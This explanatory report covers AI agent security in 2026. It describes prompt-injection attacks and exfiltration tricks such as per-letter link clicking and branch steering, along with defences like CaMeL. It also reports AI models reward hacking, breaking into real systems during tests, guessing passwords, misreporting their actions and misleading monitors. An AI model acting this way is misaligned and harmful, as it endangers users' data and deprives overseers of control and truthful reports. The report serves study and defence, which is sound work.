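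A developer can also release some of a model's abilities before others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. Staging access this way reduces the danger of deliberate misuse, but it does less to protect an office manager, whose agent can cause trouble with only ordinary access to mail and payments.

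### The comparison with human staff

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams against a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie or make threats, and the employer expects some of them to succeed. So the employer sets rules, caps the refunds each customer can receive and uses software to flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends that anyone deploying an agent place the same controls on it that a person in its position would face.

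Companies employ people knowing that some will open a malicious attachment or pay a false invoice. Refusing to use an agent because it can also make these mistakes would hold it to a standard that no employee meets. A fair comparison would include how often each one fails, how much damage the failures do and how much useful work each one does.

The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. It argued that scams exploit human inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the architecture of language models. The distinction is real, since a clerk doesn't normally mistake a sentence in an invoice for an order from the boss. But an employer who loses £10,000 to a thief loses the same sum whether the thief tricked a tired accountant or an AI agent.

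A bigger problem is that an attacker can practise on an agent. Suppose a scam would fool 1 per cent of accountants, and a thief sends it to the accountants at 1,000 different firms. The thief can expect about ten successes and cannot rehearse on those accountants beforehand. If the firms all use the same agent, the thief can buy a subscription and try different wordings in private. A version that works half the time, as the restructuring email did in testing, would succeed at about 500 firms if their settings resembled the thief's and nobody intervened. The firms could have learned very little about their risk from the original 1 per cent failure rate.

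Accountants can also phone a supplier whose request seems odd, and they know they could lose their jobs or go to prison for helping a thief. An agent can check with someone only if its designers and users have given it the means, and there is no obvious equivalent of punishment for an agent.

Once somebody discovers a trick, it is easier to protect agents against it than staff. A developer can train a model against a deceptive email and replace every copy, while some accountants may still fall for the same email a month after a training course. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person, although it says this won't always be feasible or affordable. The comparison with staff therefore gives good reasons to cap what an agent can spend or send, but much weaker reasons to assume that an agent with an accountant's error rate is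 only as risky as an accountant.

### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slower process in which organisations rearrange their work around a technology. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially where errors are dangerous and organisations demand evidence before relying on a new system. They note that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

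They also argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because whether an action is harmful depends on its surroundings. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot reliably detect whether a marketer or a thief will send it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, including from email filters, browsers and the procedures of companies that use AI. They think market pressure will often make firms prevent accidents, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Slow adoption gives these institutions time to learn from failures while the failures are still small.

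Use of OpenAI's agents doesn't appear to have grown slowly during 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that signing up for an agent is quicker than reorganising work around it, and that few companies have reorganised their accounts departments this way. This is a strong reply when the concern is plain errors, because an agent that only drafts documents for people to check can do limited damage.

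The reply is weaker for prompt injection, because the exposure begins before the slow part of adoption. An employee can connect an agent to a mailbox in a minute, which makes an attack like EchoLeak possible even if the company still works exactly as it did ten years earlier.

If developers make agents more reliable, organisations will hand over important work sooner. This could also undermine the argument from slow adoption, because organisations would have less time to adapt and the remaining failures would affect more valuable work.

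How well people will adapt is also uncertain. When OpenAI launched Atlas, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that technology and society would have to "co-evolve", and compared learning about prompt injection with learning about computer viruses in the early 2000s. Willison doubted that the average computer user ever really learned to avoid viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can still hold if software companies and employers adapt on users' behalf, for example by changing default settings, but not if it requires millions of office workers to become security experts.

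### Models held back in 2026

Staged release protects people only if developers are willing to stop when a model isn't ready. OpenAI faced this decision after its agents breached Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Withholding the second model from the public had not prevented the harm.

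OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. During the pause, it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It kept a larger training run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

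OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements. It also said that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety policy, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Based on later tests, it believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

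To test whether Astra would behave the same way, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking exercises that it could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its public safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never tried. The company called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions, and released it two days later.

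The next model was worse in some respects. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

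OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, before the public had the model, and withdrew it only weeks before launch. This is the best evidence so far that a developer will give up a release for the sake of safety. But although the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, it was less honest and more prone to overreach than its predecessor, so greater ability had not made it safer. The two faults are especially troublesome together, because a user who gets a false account of what an agent did may never discover that it overreached.

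OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into something like the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be difficult to make as rigorous, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

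Some of the developers' employees doubt that these measures will be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

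The people Mills spoke to were anonymous, and the article doesn't say what proportion of either company's staff shares their doubts. They are also worried about models stronger than those most office workers use. But they have seen models that outsiders have not, and the hidden reasoning they describe goes further than what OpenAI had reported about Astra in September. Most of the evidence then came from tests in which the company had told the model to evade its monitors. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

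OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some people at the companies would prefer to use future models only internally. Developers would then not get the experience with ordinary users that staged release is supposed to provide, and Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

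## The view that agents must be limited by design

The layered defences that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build make each attack less likely to succeed. Other researchers and officials assume that a model will sometimes obey a hostile instruction, however it is trained, and want the software around it to keep the resulting harm small. If an agent has no means of sending bank details to an unknown address, a thief's hidden instruction to send them there will fail, however persuasive it is.

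Willison, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, hold this view. So do the researchers who built CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. They all agree about the weakness but draw different conclusions from it. AI Now advises against using agents in sensitive work at all, while CaMeL's developers think engineers can make useful agents safe by restricting them.

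### Why SQL injection had a cure

Programmers prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, by keeping commands and data apart. In a parameterised query, they send the database a command with a gap for the user's text, and the database fixes the command's structure before it fills the gap. If an attacker types a command into a box meant for a supplier's name, the database only searches for a supplier with that name and finds none.

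Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. He explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. In his view, developers use markers and training to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

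Other kinds of software once had the same weakness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks, including buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program. In each case the lasting fix was a structural barrier rather than better recognition of hostile input. Processors, for example, can be set not to run anything stored in memory reserved for data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models and recommends putting checks outside the model.

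This argument shows that training can't guarantee safety, which is all that Narisetty and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that a trained model must fail often. A clerk hears orders and rumours through the same ears and still usually tells them apart. The case for limits therefore also depends on the claim that even a low failure rate is too high when someone is searching for the failures. Willison says that filter vendors often advertise that they catch 95 per cent of attacks, but that this is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

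Anthropic challenged this view in August 2026 with a commissioned test of Claude Code in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a particular program before running the tests. Programmers routinely follow such instructions, but the program could be malicious.

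David C prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its own rights on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore tells organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns about timing, because SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

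AI Now goes further and recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. This would rule out much of the way programmers use coding agents today. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted software library for security flaws, and instructions planted in the library made the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. AI Now concludes that no change to the model can fix this vulnerability. The demonstration shows that existing safeguards failed against this attack, but the claim that such safeguards will keep failing rests on the argument about architecture.

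### Three conditions that should not meet

Willison's rule is never to combine the three elements he saw in EchoLeak, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them stops an attacker from stealing the data, and Willison thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove. A mailbox alone can provide all three, because it holds private messages, strangers can write to it and the agent can send from it. Users can also combine them by accident when they connect tools from different companies, and no single vendor can prevent that.

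Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete company records, but can't send anything out, fails Meta's test. It passes Willison's because he was writing about data theft.

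### Answering customer mail under these rules

Suppose a flooring company receives 300 customer emails a day and wants an agent to answer them. The agent would read messages from strangers, look up orders that include home addresses, and send replies, so it would break both rules. A thief could ask about a delivery and add a hidden line telling the agent to include the last fifty customers' addresses in its reply.

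The shop could take away the agent's access to order records. The agent could still explain the returns policy or how to lay oak boards, but it couldn't tell customers where their deliveries were, which is probably what most of them want to know. Taking away untrusted content is even harder. Meta suggests that a personal mail agent might read only messages from trusted senders such as close friends, but a shop's customers are strangers. The shop could replace email with a form that asks for an order number and offers a menu of fixed questions. This would be much safer, but the agent would no longer answer mail.

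If the company removes the agent's ability to send email, the agent writes drafts and an employee sends them. This keeps most of the benefit, but nobody gets an answer at midnight, and the employee has to read 300 drafts carefully enough to notice the one that contains fifty addresses. If the agent can also issue refunds, Meta's rule would require approval for those too, even if the agent never sent an email.

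A less restrictive option is to limit the agent's access to private data instead of removing it. David C passes on a suggestion from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent answering Mrs Khan could then open only her orders, so a hidden instruction in her email could at worst reveal her own address to her. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest something similar for a furniture shop's chatbot, with customers proving who they are before the agent acts on an order.

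Even this has drawbacks. The company can't rely on the sender's address, which is easy to forge, so customers have to log in. Mrs Khan gets no answer about an order her husband placed. And an agent that sees only one customer at a time won't notice that six customers have complained about the same batch of warped boards.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in 2025. It allows all three conditions in one task but controls where each piece of data can go. It extends a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools.

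Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that Debenedetti's team found a gap in that proposal. A hijacked reader can't call a tool, but it can give a false answer. If asked to find Bob's email address in meeting notes, it can return an attacker's address instead, and the planner will send the document meant for Bob there.

CaMeL closes the gap by having the planner write a program. For the office manager who wants an invoice checked and the supplier told when payment will go out, the program might look roughly like this:

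```
invoice = latest_invoice("flooring supplier")
order   = purchase_order("flooring supplier")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice, answer=number)
address = ask_reader("Where should replies go?", invoice, answer=email)
if amount == order.total:
    send_email(to=address, text="Payment will go out on Friday.")
```

The planning model receives only the manager's request and the list of tools, and it writes the whole program before anything opens the invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs code one line at a time, then fetches the two documents. When a line calls the second model, the reader, the interpreter passes it the question and the invoice, and the reader must answer in the required form. The planner never receives the answer. A hidden instruction to forward every invoice therefore has no effect, because the reader has no tools and the program contains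 no step that forwards invoices.

The thief could still make the reader return a false address, so the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Any value computed from an untrusted one is also untrusted. The address is untrusted because it came from the invoice, which came from outside. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks it against a policy, such as allowing mail only to recipients the company already trusts. It sends the email if the address is the supplier's usual one, but stops and prompts the manager if the address is unknown. No language model takes part in this check, so the thief can't get past it by writing more persuasively.

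The check on the recipient doesn't protect the amount, because a hijacked reader can report whatever total makes the comparison succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, likewise explains that an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses.

### What CaMeL and its successors have achieved

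Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack cases. In the published results that Narisetty and colleagues summarise, CaMeL stopped all the attacks it was meant to stop. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

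In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and got worse results for usefulness. With its policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. The loss of usefulness evidently depends a great deal on the tasks and on how strict the policies are.

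Garby and colleagues also found ways for secret information to leak without CaMeL labeling it as secret. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the marker is never labeled secret, but anyone who sees that it still says "rich" can infer that the balance is high. Their own programming language tracks such cases, and they used proof-checking software to verify that it does.

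The agent they built in that language, Randori, adds a step called endorsement, in which the plan marks a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance, such as a bill the user has asked it to pay. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The team found that planning ahead was enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attacker needed a step that the plan would never contain. The labels mattered only in the other 47.

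Other designs also trade usefulness for security. TypeGuard, which checks an agent's programs against security rules, stopped all 105 attacks on a set of messaging tasks, but switching on its rules cut the number of tasks it completed from 15 to eight out of 21. CaMeL completed seven. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) used a simpler design that divided access to tools between agents. This separation alone let through two (0.31 per cent) of 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent. None succeeded once the agents also had to communicate in a fixed format.

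Most of these results come from attacks written before the defence existed. Defences built into models also did well against such attacks until adaptive attackers studied them. Narisetty and colleagues, who develop design-based security tools, therefore wrote an attack to fool Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the tailored attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. But the agent completed 27 per cent of its tasks instead of 45 per cent, and needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model. The team used one small model and one attack, which may have been weak. Fixed rules are plausibly harder to get round than a trained model, because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions, but few people have seriously tried yet.

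### Narrow permissions and isolated machines

Companies can apply the same idea without a special programming language. Under the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists set out in 1975, each program gets only the rights its job requires. For the invoice task, an agent would need to read mail from one supplier and open one folder of purchase orders. Its access could end with the task. A hijacked agent then couldn't open messages about salaries. Short-lived access would also make stolen credentials less valuable. The attacker who broke into Cursor found passwords and keys in old records of agents' work, and any that had expired would have been useless.

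But someone has to decide what access each task needs, and an agent limited to that access can't find a purchase order that a colleague filed in the wrong folder. Willison recommends the simpler precaution of giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

A sandbox limits the damage in another way, by giving the agent its own files and few connections to anything else. Meta gives the example of a research agent that can visit any website, but in a browser that holds none of the user's logins. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a sandbox doesn't make a database agent any less useful, although the agent can still leak data through its answers. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* points out that users often have to switch sandboxes on themselves, and quotes a warning in OpenClaw's documentation that OpenClaw's sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

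Restricted agents are often vulnerable through the connections they still have. In January 2026, Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork could contact only approved web domains, but these included Anthropic's own. The security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Willison reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a gap in Claude's web tool. The tool blocked addresses that the model had made up, which should have stopped Claude from putting stolen data in a link. But it would follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name with the links. His server recorded each letter as Claude clicked. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed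 the tool's ability to follow such links.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests more broadly. Willison approved of it because the restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings probably don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

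CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it knows what the documents contain. This suits AgentDojo, where only six of the 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 longer tasks that all require one. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the customer to log in first, and the agent has to follow that instruction while ignoring a malicious one in an advertisement. The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, a separate model that Meta trained to resist injected instructions.

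| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which lets a checker approve changes to the plan | 30% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL was perfectly secure because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence, which counts against the view that agents must be limited by design. However, they used a generic attack that anyone could copy. In earlier research that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted their methods to Meta SecAlign succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The setting was different, but an attacker with something to gain would be more likely to adapt than to use a generic attack.

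One reply is that planners can anticipate more than people expect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner writes a branch for each situation it predicts could arise, such as a cookie banner that the agent has to close. Each plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the restriction, the system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

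An attacker still couldn't add an action to these plans, but could influence which branch the agent took, an attack the researchers call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked through to a site they had chosen. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's developers, accept that limits will rule out some tasks. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and instead ask which narrower agents would still be useful. They argue that a mail assistant should rarely need to base its next step on a stranger's message, because the user's request determines the steps. This is convincing when the request is to check an invoice,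 but much less so when it is to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox, which is closer to what the always-on agents that Microsoft and OpenAI introduced in 2026 do.

No amount of planning helps when a user tells an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, because the agent has to either trust the file or refuse. Garby and colleagues found such requests among the few failures or declared exceptions of several independently built systems, and they regard them as a limit on what tracking the flow of data can achieve.

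### Limits that people switch off

CaMeL's developers concede that somebody has to write and maintain its policies, and that users may tire of its approval requests and accept everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. AI Now doubts that approval prompts work well for people in a hurry, who may not have time to judge what they are approving.

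Users can also turn protections off to save time. Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (July 2026) that a different browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's mail and documents by forging a click. Manifold Security, which discovered the flaw, rated it high severity by default but critical for anyone who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the mail and documents silently.

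A sensible reply is to set limits that users cannot waive. For example, an employer can cap an agent's spending or not give it a tool for deleting mail. But strict limits may drive people to a less restricted product. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that designs that separate reading from acting often lose so much usefulness that they are impractical for some tasks. OpenAI seems to have made a similar judgement about Lockdown Mode, which it leaves off by default. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it for people at higher risk.

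### Harm without an outside channel

Cutting off an agent's outgoing connections doesn't help against an attacker who wants it to approve a false invoice or leave an urgent warning out of a morning summary. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode, and CaMeL's developers say they don't aim to defend against misleading text.

Designers can reduce this danger by limiting the answers the reading model can give. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for the month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can then be mistaken for an invoice, but it can't change how the agent treats the other files. Meta's rule helps with deletions and payments, since it counts any change an agent makes. Neither measure helps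 much with free-text summaries, because a summary has to draw on whatever the document contains.

All these designs also assume that the user's request and the model that turns it into a plan can be trusted. Meta warns that its rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. If CaMeL's planner included a step to edit the purchase order so that it matched the invoice, CaMeL's labels might not block the edit, because the step did not come from an outsider's text. Read-only access to purchase orders would prevent the edit, whatever prompted it.

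## The view that the agent's own judgement is the greater danger

Some alignment researchers worry more about an agent's own judgement than about hostile content, because the agent relies on its judgement in every task, while an attacker first has to get instructions in front of it. For example, if an employer removes an agent's permission to edit purchase orders, an agent that treats the restriction as an obstacle may look for another way to make the change.

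Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of models on human feedback, holds an extreme form of this view. According to Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers at the laboratories have made a narrower case from their own models' behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of break-ins by Claude models, concluding that current training can probably correct the faults it found, but that nobody yet knows how to make far more powerful models reliable.

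### How training could teach an agent to push past limits

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewards successful attempts. Suppose the model's task is to update a customer record, but the program opens on a login page and nobody has supplied a password. The model gets no reward if it stops and reports the problem, but if it guesses the password and updates the record, it is rewarded and becomes more likely to act that way again. The score doesn't reflect the broken rule unless somebody has built a check for it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend.

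Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that a small share of the model's training tasks rewarded guessing passwords. An audit then found that about half of the environments for practising computer use rewarded cheating or made it possible. Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training. It had missed the problem partly because it had tested the tasks on older, weaker models, which didn't find the shortcuts.

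The researchers then gave Claude models new tasks with a login page and no password. Every model tried to get credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to tamper more seriously in about a fifth of its runs. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that these particular tasks caused the habit, because all the models behaved this way.

Two experiments in the September assessment come closer to showing cause. In one, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38 per cent of runs.

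The other experiment tested a remedy. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Researchers took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks that teach appropriate boundaries, including some of these impossible ones. They then scored how far the model twisted evidence to justify carrying on, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The median score fell from 6 to 2. The released version of Mythos 5 scored 4.

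Anthropic left its early versions of these tasks out of the released model. Weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version also asked fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. But office workers would probably have preferred the same version, since an agent that stops to ask is annoying on the many days when nothing is wrong.

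Some of the evidence fits the mechanism less well. Anthropic searched its training records for mild cases in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. These made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes. They didn't become more common as training went on, although one would expect them to if the rewards were teaching the habit. Anthropic found no single root cause.

### Misreading, knowing overreach and separate aims

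Suppose an office manager asks an agent to get an invoice paid, but the accounts system blocks the payment because the agent isn't authorised to make it. The agent finds a colleague's password on a shared drive and uses it. If it thought the manager's request allowed it to use the password, it misread the scope of its task. If it recognised that nobody had authorised this but went ahead to get the invoice paid, it knowingly overreached. If it used the password for something the task didn't need, such as keeping access to the accounts for itself, it was pursuing a separate aim.

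The payment might look the same in the company's records in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions should correct a misreading, but they may do little to stop an agent that knowingly oversteps a limit. An agent with a separate aim could follow every instruction until it had a chance to act unobserved.

Anthropic has seen agents misread their situation, agents knowingly overreach, and many cases in between. It found no sign that agents had a separate aim, either in the four break-ins it assessed or in its monitoring of everyday use at the company. This evidence is far from supporting a forecast of takeover.

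### Break-ins during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had entered real organisations' systems. The September assessment added a fourth, which the first review had missed.

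All four began with an exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a mistake in setting up the exercises, which an outside partner had built. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic had asked for a break-in, so the models' fault was failing to recognise, or to care, that these machines belonged to somebody else.

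Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the information in the fictional company's system, so it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real but attacked it anyway, downloading users' records and deleting an account. Researchers later paused copies of the run and questioned the model. It agreed that the company was real 89 per cent of the time, but also claimed to have authorisation 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. The model could evidently work out that it lacked authorisation, but it had hardly ever raised the question without being asked.

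Partway through an exercise, the exercise automatically shut down the machine that an unreleased research model was targeting. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name, and in July Anthropic took this as encouraging. But when researchers reran the episode from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

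In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. It eventually got into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic worries about this case least because the model had tried to stop.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and never tested that conclusion.

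To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the stronger signs. It dropped its original route only when told bluntly that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

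This behaviour is hard to classify as either misreading or knowing overreach. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but it acted almost the same whether or not that was true. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read. Tools for examining the model's internal activity found weak signs of doubt that it had not expressed, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

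Anthropic changed its judgement as this evidence came in. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, arguing that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of an exercise. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed. It now blamed "biased reasoning" in favour of carrying on, and "recklessness" about the harm that might follow. It considered these more serious forms of faults it already knew about. The models had worked alone and had not tried to hide what they did.

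In another incident, the model's internet access was intentional. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Mythos 5 access for its own cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model acted without authorisation in nine of 43 tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to persuade the developers to accept it, a deception that is hard to explain as a misread instruction. Anthropic judged this behaviour severe, as Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

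The problem extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and Google have both confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

### How often agents overreach

Few office workers ask an agent to hack anything, so Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use agents is more relevant to them. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and did so to finish the user's task.

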